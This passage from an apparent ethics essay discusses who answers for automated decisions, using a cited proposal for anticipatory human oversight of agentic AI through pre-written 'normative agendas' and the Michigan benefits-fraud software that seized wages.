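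Someone must still decide to use the machine and choose its rules, so the burden of a tragic choice may move to a hospital committee rather than disappear. It would probably be lighter there, because the committee chooses a rule before it knows who will die. The argument for sparing people this burden also applies only to choices that really are tragic. A fraud alert does not involve one, because the person flagged either hid income or did not, and someone could usually find out by checking. An agency that left the matter to software would only be saving its staff some work.

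Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a third reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Approving every step an agent takes would defeat the purpose of using one, and looking only at overall patterns might reveal harm too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do much of their oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" containing rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a human. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader, who cannot read dozens of messages an hour but can specify in advance what is confidential.

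A fraud agent could work the same way. The agency might instruct it never to treat silence as an admission, never to take wages until a person has spoken to the claimant, and to hand over any case in which two records conflict. On the Delft account, these instructions would make the agent track the agency's broader and more distant reasons, such as its commitment to treating claimants fairly.

Whoever sets the agenda also takes on what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. She must account for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues thus distinguish having to answer from deserving blame, which Matthias conflates. A director who had taken every reasonable precaution might deserve no punishment for a false accusation, but the accused man could still demand her reasons, and she would have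 to give them.

Strict answerability depends partly on luck. Two directors might write the same agenda, and only one might have to face a man whose wages the agent wrongly took. That seems tolerable if she owes him only an explanation, but less so if her superiors treat the explanation as a confession. The agency might also create a new crumple zone by naming a junior employee as the person in charge of an agenda she had no power to write. The person held answerable must have had a real opportunity to take precautions earlier. Somebody in Michigan did have that opportunity, because the rule allowing the agency to take the wages of people who did not reply was in place before the software sent its first questionnaire.
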